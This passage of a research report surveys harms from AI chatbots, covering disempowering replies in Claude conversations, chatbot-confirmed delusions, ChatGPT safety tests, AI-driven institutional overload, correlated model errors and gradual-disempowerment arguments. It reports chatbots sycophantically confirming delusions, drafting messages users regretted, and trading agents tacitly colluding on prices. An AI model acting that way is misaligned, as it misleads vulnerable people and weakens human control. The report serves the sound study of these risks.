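The other two types mostly stayed at the same level. People who asked Claude for moral verdicts tended to ask for several about the same situation, and people who wanted scripts for messages came back for the next script. This looks more like a habit of delegating than an escalating pattern.

In a smaller number of conversations, users appeared to have acted on what they read. Signs of this appeared in 0.048% of conversations for reality distortion and 0.018% for action distortion. In the reality distortion cases, users had cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. In the action distortion cases, some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The team thinks these figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never come back to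 tell the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person from one week to the next. They observed escalation within long conversations, but escalation over weeks is still an inference.

### Ratings and the rise during 2025

Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. User ratings may therefore not push developers away from these conversations.

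The pattern changed once users had apparently acted. Approval fell well below average when there were signs of actual value-judgement or action distortion, often because the user was expressing regret, but it stayed above average for actual reality distortion. People who have adopted a false belief do not know that it is false, so developers cannot detect the problem from their ratings.

Training does not necessarily encourage disempowering replies just because users rate them highly. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which scores answers by predicting which ones people will like. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a standard preference model to select among them. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model therefore did not correct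 the problem, though selecting by raw ratings might have made it worse.

Among the same rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, and the team does not think the new models can fully explain it.

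The growth in personal topics over the year explains at most part of the rise in the rate of conversations with disempowerment potential, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more comfortable revealing that they were vulnerable, or more vulnerable users may have started to give ratings. The mix of feedback may also have changed as the models improved. For example, if 1,000 people rate their conversations and 30 of them have had one with disempowerment potential, the rate is 3%. If 400 of the 1,000 are complaining about wrong answers and a better model cuts those complaints to 100, only 700 ratings remain, and the same 30 conversations make up 4.3% of them.

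Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations for the rise. Their data are a good reason to keep measuring but do not show that Claude became more harmful during 2025.

### Delusions and chatbots

Delusions are the most serious harm that people have linked to this loop. A delusion is a false belief that persists despite contrary evidence. It is a common symptom of psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality.

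Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested in a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, he reasoned that the conversations seem real while the technology behind them is hard to understand, which leaves room for paranoia. Later writers have put more weight on chatbots' tendency to agree with users. The review describes a proposed "amplification spiral", in which a chatbot adapts to a user's language and helps to elaborate a delusional idea.

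Østergaard's warning was specific enough that a developer could have built a test from it by giving a chatbot a delusional claim and checking whether it agreed. But in 2023 the warning was based on little more than informed guesswork. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes him as saying that it came from a "gut feeling" after he had tried the chatbots himself.

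By 2025, researchers had possible cases of chatbot-related delusions to discuss, as Østergaard (2025) indicated in the title *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases*. He told the university that he was quite sure chatbots could cause delusions, but that researchers still had to test the idea. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, used the popular term "AI psychosis" as a descriptive label without making a causal claim.

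The clinical literature was still thin in 2026. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles, six of them conceptual. The seventh, by Yeung and colleagues, tested several chatbots with simulated users whose thoughts became increasingly delusional. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and did so more readily when the user only hinted at them. A test that uses only blatant delusions may therefore miss a model that reinforces subtle ones.

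Individual cases provide more detail but are hard to interpret. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, was written with access to the patient's conversations. He had used a chatbot at length to make sense of a psychedelic experience, and it reframed his symptoms as a spiritual awakening. The report argues convincingly that some of the content of his delusions came from the chatbot, but its title attributes the psychosis to a substance. Collections of cases can look stronger than they are. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a 2026 review that proposes a "delusional feedback loop", includes an expert letter and another literature review among its numbered cases.

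The closest thing to population-level evidence comes from Danish health records. According to *Paranoid?*, an article in the medical trade publication The Medical Republic, psychiatrists at Aarhus analysed records from around 54,000 people and concluded that chatbots were reinforcing delusions in patients prone to psychosis. A chatbot appears in a record only if the patient brings it up and a clinician writes it down, so a study like this can miss many cases. It also cannot show how the same patients would have fared without the chatbot.

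Heavy chatbot use may be an early symptom of psychosis rather than a cause, since someone on the edge of psychosis may sleep badly, avoid other people and spend the night online. According to the scoping review, people in a first episode of psychosis often consult search engines about their delusional perceptions, and chatbots can now take the place of search engines. Chatbots would therefore appear in many patients' histories even if they had no effect. Some overlap would also occur by chance, because among a product's hundreds of millions of users, many will develop psychosis in any given year.

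These objections apply more strongly to the claim that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well than to Østergaard's original hypothesis, which concerned people already at risk. A delusion that began without a chatbot can still grow when a chatbot repeatedly confirms it. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose such a mechanism, in which a person's existing vulnerability and pattern of use combine with the model's sycophancy and false statements. The simulated conversations and the Claude study show that models sometimes confirm delusions. How much this worsens a patient's illness is still unknown, and *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

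### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first company estimates for ChatGPT, the largest chatbot. The percentages in this table are OpenAI's, and the last column applies them to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
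| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so their numbers should not be added. OpenAI also warns that small differences in method can change the figures greatly because the events are so rare. Suppose that 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake.

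The estimates describe ChatGPT's users but do not measure its effect on them. People in distress use every popular service, and some may turn to a chatbot because they are in distress. To find an effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who do not use a chatbot, or follow the same people over time. The number of vulnerable users still matters to developers, whatever the cause of their distress, because a bad reply can harm these users more than others.

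### When these risks entered the standard tests

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had standard tests for suicide and self-harm but none for emotional reliance or for delusions and mania. It had been researching emotional reliance since at least the spring. Later that year, OpenAI said its safeguards for long conversations needed strengthening.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests on 27 October for two risks: emotional reliance, and delusions, psychosis and mania. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests. When OpenAI ran the new tests on the model it had released in August, 51% of replies complied with company policy on emotional reliance and 27% complied with policy on delusions, psychosis and mania. An updated model released on 3 October scored 98% and 93%, respectively. The August model's low scores show that a test could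 have found serious weaknesses before launch. They do not show that most users in distress received bad replies, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models were handling poorly.

The two tests became part of the standard review before release, and OpenAI reported the results for GPT-5.1 in an addendum on 12 November 2025. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on both tests than the October model, though better than the August one. OpenAI released it anyway and said it would keep investigating. Outsiders had little means of judging the tests. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the addendum gave "vanishingly little detail" about what they contained.

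In March 2026, OpenAI changed its testing method. Its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes, so each conversation can take a different course. The tests grade all of the model's replies instead of only the last. On emotional reliance, 99.2% of GPT-5.3 Instant's messages complied with policy, compared with 95.2% for GPT-5.2 Instant. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports a further improvement.

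Tests with simulated users let the user's replies depend on what the model says, which fixed dialogues do not. But they still grade the model's messages, and a simulated user cannot lose sleep or stop seeing friends over two months. A series of messages can also encourage someone to rely on the chatbot even when each message complies with policy.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) adds separate tests for users under 18 that include emotional reliance. It also describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and reports results for self-harm and violence. An earlier OpenAI post on recognising risks that become clear only over time likewise limited that work to self-harm and harm to others, leaving out emotional reliance, which almost by definition develops across conversations.

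### Companionship, loneliness and dependence

People can become attached to general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. Sharma and colleagues cite a study of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, which found that several had started with practical tasks and gradually came to use the chatbot for companionship. In their own data, users in conversations with moderate or severe attachment most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and romantic partnerships were also common. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* puts the share of people who use chatbots for mental health at roughly 25% to 50%. Some of the underlying surveys covered only people who already used chatbots, so the upper figure does not describe the general population.

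Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, in which 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion. Of those users, 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and 6% spent less.

These figures cannot show whether the 6% withdrew from their friends because of the AI or turned to it because they were already lonely. Most of the teenagers who used AI companions still spent more time with friends, which suggests that isolated people are not the only users.

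Heavy dependence may be different. Among Claude conversations with moderate or severe signs of reliance, about a quarter involved users whose other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. Most of the others had some support, and the chatbot seemed to fill the gaps. This fits both the objection that vulnerable people seek out chatbots and the loop in which a person with fewer friends has less to counter the chatbot's influence, and both can be true of the same person.

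Trials can help separate cause from selection. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) followed close to 1,000 people for 28 days. Those who used ChatGPT most reported more signs of dependence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how much time to spend using it. The link between heavy use and dependence therefore has the same weakness as one found in a survey, because people already inclined to depend on the chatbot may have chosen to use it more.

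There is firmer evidence that a model's agreement changes what people are willing to do. Sharma and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues on real conflicts between people, in which talking to a sycophantic model made participants less willing to repair the relationship. This effect is short-term, but it is directly relevant to the case of the woman and her colleague.

Many users say that chatbots help them, and according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, many of the benefits are real. Someone anxious at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to. But Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of the psychological effects of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. An average effect near zero could mean that chatbots make little difference to most people, or that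 they help some and harm others.

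## Harms to institutions and to people who never used the system

A customer whose bank has overcharged her can ask a chatbot to write a complaint to the regulator. If the letter is polite and accurate and she gets her money back, both she and anyone testing the model would count this as a success. But if a million other customers do the same, the regulator's staff fall behind, and a man who wrote his own letter waits months for an answer. The delay harms him even though he has never used a chatbot, and it can happen even if every letter is good.

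*AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* points out that institutions relied on the effort of writing to limit the number of submissions they received. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, lists 50 examples, including cover letters, insurance claims, patent applications and public comments on proposed regulations. Effort also carried information, since someone who spent an evening on a job application probably wanted the job. A chatbot removes most of the writer's effort, but somebody still has to check the text.

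### Why delays rise suddenly near capacity

Suppose an office can check μ items a day and receives λ items a day. Queueing theory gives the average time W between an item's arrival and a decision:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

The formula assumes that items arrive at random, that most take a short time to check and a few take very long (an exponential distribution), and that the office handles them one at a time. For an office that can check 100 items in an eight-hour day, it gives these results:

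| Items received per day | Average time to a decision | Average number of items in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days (24 minutes) | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 days (1 hour 36 minutes) | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 110 | No stable average | Grows by about 10 a day |

Going from 80 items to 95 makes the delay four times as long, and going from 95 to 99 makes it another five times as long. This happens because work arrives unevenly. Staff who run out of items on a quiet morning cannot save the idle time for a busy afternoon. An office that receives 80 items has enough slack to clear the afternoon's backlog quickly, while one that receives 99 can reduce it by only about one item a day.

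Once arrivals reach capacity, the backlog has no upper limit. At 110 arrivals a day, the backlog would reach about 2,500 items after 250 working days, or 25 days' work. Managers who tracked only arrivals would have seen modest growth and little warning of the backlog.

AI can cause the same delay without increasing the number of items if each one takes longer to check. If arrivals stay at 80 but longer, more legalistic letters cut the office's capacity from 100 to 81, the average time to a decision rises from 24 minutes to a full day. Something like this may be happening in Britain. *UK state bodies struggle with a barrage of chatbot-generated complaints* (Syzov, 2026), a report in Ukrainian, quotes a senior caseworker for a Labour MP who estimates that AI was used in writing half the emails her office receives. She has ten years' experience and finds the new messages more complex and slower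 to deal with.

A small increase in capacity can undo much of the damage. If the office that receives 99 items can check 110 instead of 100, the average time falls from a day to about 44 minutes. Overload need not be permanent if someone pays for the extra staff or tools.

In real offices, people also give up waiting, managers close the inbox, and tired staff skim, none of which the formula includes. Overload may therefore lead to worse decisions while waiting times look normal.

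### Where overload has appeared

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents and named this harm "overburdening ecosystems". The paper defines it as using generative AI to pollute a space meant for human productivity or creativity, such as a job application portal. The term covers the immediate burden on the people who have to tell AI work from human work. The definition fits courts and complaints offices less well, because many of the AI-written submissions they receive have merit, but their staff face the same strain.

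A well-known case is the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. As far as the editors could tell, many people had pasted the magazine's guidelines into a chatbot and sent in the result. Closing submissions also shut out writers who had never used AI.

Courts cannot close in the same way, and by 2026 judges were complaining openly. Chatbots sometimes invent legal cases, so a judge or opposing lawyer has to look up each citation and, if the case exists, read enough of it to see whether it supports the argument. In June, *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) described a wave of suits by people without lawyers against mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments. Attorneys found fabricated citations and debunked arguments throughout the suits.

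Lawyers also submit poor arguments written with AI. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three Florida judges rebuked a family attorney in September for "frivolous, scattershot arguments" written with AI, and warned of a threat to the courts' ability to function. In October, Susan Griffin, a British Columbia appeal judge, said that AI had introduced problems of access to justice. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that her warning concerned irrelevant filings. Judges who spend time on these filings have less time for other litigants, who may not have used AI.

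The best available figure comes from California. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026, excluding debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. This shows that AI use is common in lawsuits, but not that it has increased their number, because many of these people might have sued anyway with worse-written filings. The full title of Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* adds that "proving it is another matter". If AI has led to more lawsuits, some of the extra ones will have merit. A tenant with a strong claim who could never afford a lawyer is better off with a chatbot, and hearing her case is part of the court's job even if it slows the court down.

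Public bodies face the same mixture of good and bad submissions. Chen (2026) reports in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* that complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, had increased fivefold by September 2026, and attributes the rise to ordinary people using AI. Complaints were already rising quickly before chatbots became popular, so AI is unlikely to be the only cause. In Britain the problem is nicknamed "AI clog", a term that appears in the headline of TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'*.

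Even a small number of reports can overload a software project. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Some projects also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report security flaws. One project that did so was curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that it was receiving about two security reports a week. About a fifth looked like low-quality AI text, and only about 5% had described a real flaw. Each report could occupy three or four people for half an hour or more. The project ended its bounty in January 2026, so it no longer pays people who report real flaws.

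In hiring, chatbot-written cover letters take up employers' time and also put able applicants who write their own letters at a disadvantage. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Before chatbots, employers there favoured applicants who tailored their letters to the job. The study then simulated a market in which such letters took no effort to write, so employers could learn nothing from them. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The data on past hiring are real, but both percentages are a model's estimates.

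Inside a company, programmers with AI tools can propose changes faster than their colleagues can check them, which creates the same kind of queue. But the company pays for both the writing and the checking, so it has a reason to keep them in balance. A court or a volunteer project, by contrast, has to do the checking while someone else benefits from the writing. Li and colleagues found a similar split in the incidents they studied, most of which harmed people or organisations that had not used the system.

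Institutions have started to use AI to check what they receive. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), a version of the essay that describes Clarkesworld, says that courts use it to triage cases, employers to screen applicants, and peer reviewers to assess papers that may be AI-generated. If AI can check as cheaply as it writes, the overload may last only a few years. But the checking also has to be good, and many institutions will probably buy it from the same few companies.

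### When everyone relies on the same model

Suppose ten employers each screen applicants with software that wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good candidate is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, one in ten good candidates is rejected by every employer. Testing any one employer's software would show a 10% error rate in both cases.

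This is a correlated failure, in which many decisions go wrong together because they share a cause. A shared model may still be the better choice if it is more accurate than the alternatives. With a 2% error rate, it would wrong far fewer people per employer, but the same people would lose out at every employer because none would judge them independently.

Buying models from different suppliers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The study measured shared errors on tests, including one on screening CVs. It is still unknown how often real employers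 have turned away the same person for the same bad reason.

Trouble can also arise when every system works correctly. A million households might each tell an AI agent, a system that acts on its owner's behalf, to charge the car when electricity is cheapest. If every agent picks two in the morning, demand will jump, the price will rise, and the local grid may fail. A developer that tested one agent in one house would not find this problem.

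*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* describes several such patterns. In its electricity scenario, trading agents behave like a herd and make prices unstable. They may also tacitly collude, keeping prices high without ever agreeing to. In its welfare scenario, interacting agents produce an implicit social score. Regulators can use these scenarios to see what to watch for. The basic mechanism is real, since older trading software has already caused flash crashes, in which prices plunge as programs react to one another. Its effects in grids or welfare offices run by newer AI agents have been projected but not measured.

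### Changes too slow to count as events

Some harms may take years to build up and involve no single failure. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 academic documents on large-scale risks and sorted the risks into 13 categories, including damage to democracy and concentration of power. They concluded that such risks tend to be cumulative and rarely have a single source. They recorded what academics had written without judging how plausible it was.

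The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) finds that misuse, false information and failures in critical systems have already caused considerable harm. It describes longer-term effects on employment and education as gradually accumulating, and says that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

Slow harms create what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may commit to measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. The dilemma is most severe for two arguments that project today's trends forward to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

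### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Institutions would hand one task after another to AI, each time for good reasons, until they no longer needed people and stopped serving them.

The argument starts from the claim that institutions look after people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture that left its members unable to work would not have lasted. One objection is that people with little economic value to the state can still do well. Pensioners in many democracies, for example, do little paid work but have great influence because they vote. This is encouraging but doesn't settle the question, since working people still fund the pensions and run the elections.

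Kulveit and colleagues then expect AI to take over most work and decision-making, because firms and states that keep people in these roles will fall behind their rivals. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this leaves out workers' resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička also thinks the shock may be milder in the European Union because of its labour protections.

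This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth, uniform decline, but a weaker reason to think the decline will stop. Jedlička grants that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect and that current protests are too small to halt AI. Jedlička also reports that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to hold off a revolution.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that people who are no longer needed don't have to lose their influence, because they can own things. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. It acknowledges that most people could lose out badly, since only a small fraction own much capital and states would have less reason to care about the rest. But a few people would then hold extreme power,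 so humanity as a whole would not have lost it. It offers a guess that a world in which AI is well aligned and everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

A defender can reply that shareholders who cannot follow what their AI-run companies do may own them without controlling them, and that an AI system that faithfully serves a company or a ministry may still not serve people in general. This reply has some force, but it needs a concrete account of how the richest and best-informed people on Earth would fail to notice or act. The best account in the notes is that hundreds of firms compete to sell AI products that flatter users and play down long-term dangers, and people adopt beliefs that excuse the results. That account depends on AI staying moderately misaligned for years, even though millions of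 AI systems would be working on alignment.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losses in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to weaken the laws that protect them. Jedlička replies that they consider only the feedback that makes things worse, when visible harm also provokes strikes, new laws and changes in taste. The notes make a similar point about culture, that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and others will copy those who flourish.

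The final step in the argument is that the loss of power would be global and permanent. A slow process, however, would give people time to understand it and respond, with powerful AI to help them. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so few people would have to reach an agreement, but those people may be benefiting from the process. The argument therefore works better as a warning that most people could lose power than as a forecast that everyone will.

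So far, observers have seen only the earliest stages, in which AI takes over tasks and people defer to its advice. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the economic version as a chain in which AI becomes capable, firms adopt it widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they cannot afford to live. The last step depends on whether governments share out the gains, a political choice that model testing cannot predict.

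### Accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out an "accumulative hypothesis", in which a series of smaller disruptions can gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the "decisive" view, in which a single superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly. The hypothesis also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which the economy may run smoothly while it stops serving people.

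Her illustration is set in 2040 and combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and distrust, economic upheaval, and rights violations. The table lists its steps with the strongest objection to each.

| Step in the argument | What happens in the 2040 scenario | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Many AI systems each cause limited disruption | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and disinformation and hacking are routine | Institutions may repair one disruption before the next arrives |
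| The disruptions spread between sectors | A cyberattack on power grids across three continents causes blackouts and then market crashes | Links between sectors also carry help, and operators can cut them in an emergency |
| They amplify one another | Distrust left by years of disinformation hampers the emergency response | Visible harm provokes reform, which Jedlička says the scenario ignores |
| Society becomes less able to correct itself | Governments facing crises at home cannot coordinate | Nobody can yet say where the critical threshold lies |
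| A trigger causes permanent collapse | Regional conflicts grow into larger wars | Past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects |

Kasirzadeh answers the objection about past collapses by pointing out that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but most economies were growing again within a year or two, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent.

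She also considers the complaint that the model is too complicated to predict anything. She replies that the complexity is real and that governments should therefore monitor how harms combine. That is reasonable advice, but it does not make the catastrophe more probable. She acknowledges that researchers do not know how the feedback loops interact, and she leaves setting thresholds to other work.

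The evidence is strongest for the early steps. AI-assisted fraud, disinformation and overload already exist, and a court with a long backlog has less capacity to handle the next crisis. Researchers have not shown that such strains are adding up across sectors faster than institutions can recover.

The scenario's trigger also makes the argument hard to assess. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so readers cannot tell how much of the collapse comes from the smaller harms that preceded it. Kasirzadeh proposes computer simulations as a next step. Running the same attack on two simulated societies, one with the earlier disruptions and one without, would at least separate the effect of the attack from the effect of those disruptions.

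## Why lists built from known failures miss risks

A common explanation for missed risks is that developers work from lists of things that have already gone wrong. The full argument has four premises:

1. People compile risk lists from research papers, existing policies and past incidents.
2. These sources favour harms that are sudden, visible and easy to trace to an AI system.
3. Developers write tests for the risks on their lists.
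4. Developers use the test results to decide whether to launch.

If all four are true, a harm that is slow, hidden or has several causes can reach the public without anyone having looked for it. For example, an accountant might let an AI agent check invoices for two years and gradually lose the ability to spot a forged one. No newspaper would report this, because nothing happened on any particular day, so the case would never enter an incident database. A developer whose list came from that database would not have lost skills on it, and so would not test for them or have reason to delay a launch because of them.

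The argument that lists built from known failures miss risks applies well to incident records but less well to research, since researchers have written a great deal about harms that develop slowly. Many risks are missed later, when developers turn a list into tests.

### Where the entries come from

The first premise is largely true, but some lists also rely on foresight, including DeepMind's, for which researchers held workshops. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) took a more systematic approach in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*. They took 2,078 computer-based job tasks from O*NET, an American government database of occupations, and had a language model suggest up to five ways an AI agent could cause harm in each. About 21% of the resulting 8,356 scenarios concerned "capability erosion", in which workers lose skills or stop checking what the agent does. The accountant's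 problem is therefore easy to find by starting from jobs instead of news reports.

The method depends on past knowledge more than it seems to, because the model that generates the scenarios was trained on existing text. A second language model rated the scenarios 1.8 out of 5 for originality on average, while 45 workers rated a sample at about 3. La Malfa and colleagues interpret the model's low score as a sign that the scenarios are well grounded, but it could equally mean that the first model reproduced familiar risks.

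The imagined scenarios also missed a category, geopolitical and security risks, partly because the model generated them one job task at a time. That category, one of 15 in the final taxonomy, came entirely from the 222 real workplace incidents and 11 documented agent failures that the team added.

### Which harms leave a record

The second premise holds for incident databases almost by definition. Li and colleagues took their 499 generative AI incidents from two databases that define an incident as a single event, and one also requires the event to be sudden. The researchers expect people to over-report sensational or familiar harms, such as deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of real people). They expect companies to under-report faults found during development, since they have little reason to publish them. Students and employees who use AI without permission also tend to hide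 it.

An omission of this kind can carry over into later research. Only three of the 499 incidents involved "resource demands", the physical and human resources used to build and run a model. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), a survey by much the same team, was based on the failures found in those incidents. It left out resource demands because they seldom show up in a single use of a chatbot. The 960 American participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as false statements, but often unaware of failures earlier in development, such as in how developers collect data. A list based on public concern would therefore have some of the same gaps as one based on news reports.

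Research papers have a different bias, as a comparison by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, shows. It used three sources:

- **Developers:** 461,181 model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on Hugging Face, as of July 2024. These contained 37,401 mentions of risks, including repeats.
- **Researchers:** the MIT repository, which then held 967 risks.
- **Recorded harm:** 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025, based on 4,406 media reports.

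The MIT group had already sorted its entries into seven domains. Rao and colleagues used a language model to sort the other two sources in the same way. They ran it three times on each item and kept categories that came up at least twice.

| Domain | Developers' model cards | MIT repository | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity (bias) | 44% | About 40%, together with the next row | 27% |
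| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | See above | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The combined MIT figure for the first two rows is what remains after subtracting the other five.

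The last two rows, which contain most of the slow harms, make up a quarter of researchers' entries but only 6% of incidents, so the second premise holds for incidents but not for research papers. Rao and colleagues regard the researchers as forward-looking, because effects on whole societies take longer to appear and are harder to trace. But the figures would look the same if researchers worried too much about harms that never happen.

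Rao and colleagues also conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use and misinformation. This is convincing for developers, whose model cards seldom mention malicious use although it accounts for more than a fifth of incidents, but less so for researchers, since one in six of their entries concerns malicious use.

The share of a list's entries that concern a risk shows how much attention the risk received, not how well the list covers it. One precise entry on investment scams may be more useful than ten vague ones. Because the shares must add up to 100%, adding 50 entries on unemployment also lowers the share for fraud, even if nobody removes an entry.

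The three sources also cover different systems. Language models dominate Hugging Face, while the incident database includes all kinds of AI, such as a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers. Hobbyists as well as large companies write model cards, so the developers' column is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic draws up its internal lists.

### From a list to a test

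Developers also test for things that are not on their lists. A red team can pursue something unexpected, and expert testers can raise doubts. But as the GPT-4o launch showed, developers may give little weight to a doubt that no test score supports. The third premise is therefore close enough to the truth for the argument to work.

Many developers list no risks. Rao and colleagues found a section on risks in 64,116 of the model cards, or 14%, down from 17% in 2022. Most of these sections still contained only the template's request for information. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, named any risk. Of the risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates of others. Rao and colleagues suspect that developers who adapt an existing model often reuse the text of its card. The copied section then describes the original model and leaves out any risk that the adaptation added.

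Many existing entries are too vague to test, such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion". One entry for a text-to-video model is "outputs realistic faces", which a tester could quickly confirm without learning anything about the risk of fraud. Rao and colleagues recommend that every entry describe at least the situation in which harm might occur. A tester would know what to try if the entry were "a scammer imitates a company's finance director on a video call".

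The largest companies have more precise lists, but these focus on the model itself. Ziosi and colleagues find that many company safety frameworks examine a model's abilities and tendencies more systematically than its setting or its "affordances", meaning what the surrounding product allows the model to do, for example through a memory feature.

A developer can fairly say that it cannot list every setting in which other companies might use a general-purpose model. A hospital that builds a dosage tool, for example, knows more about its own wards than the model's developer does. But a developer cannot say the same about its own products. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it, decides whether to give ChatGPT memory, and has records of how people use it.

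### From a test to a launch

Test results are only one influence on the decision to launch a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, for example, despite slightly worse results on two safety tests. Such cases strengthen the argument. If a company sometimes launches a model despite a poor test result, a risk with no test result is even less likely to stop a launch.

A longer list of risks is of limited use by itself. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten risk assessment techniques popular in industries such as aviation, finance and nuclear power. They note that assessing risks may be easier and cheaper than acting on the results, and that assessment is worthwhile only if it affects decisions.

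### How many harms the lists have missed

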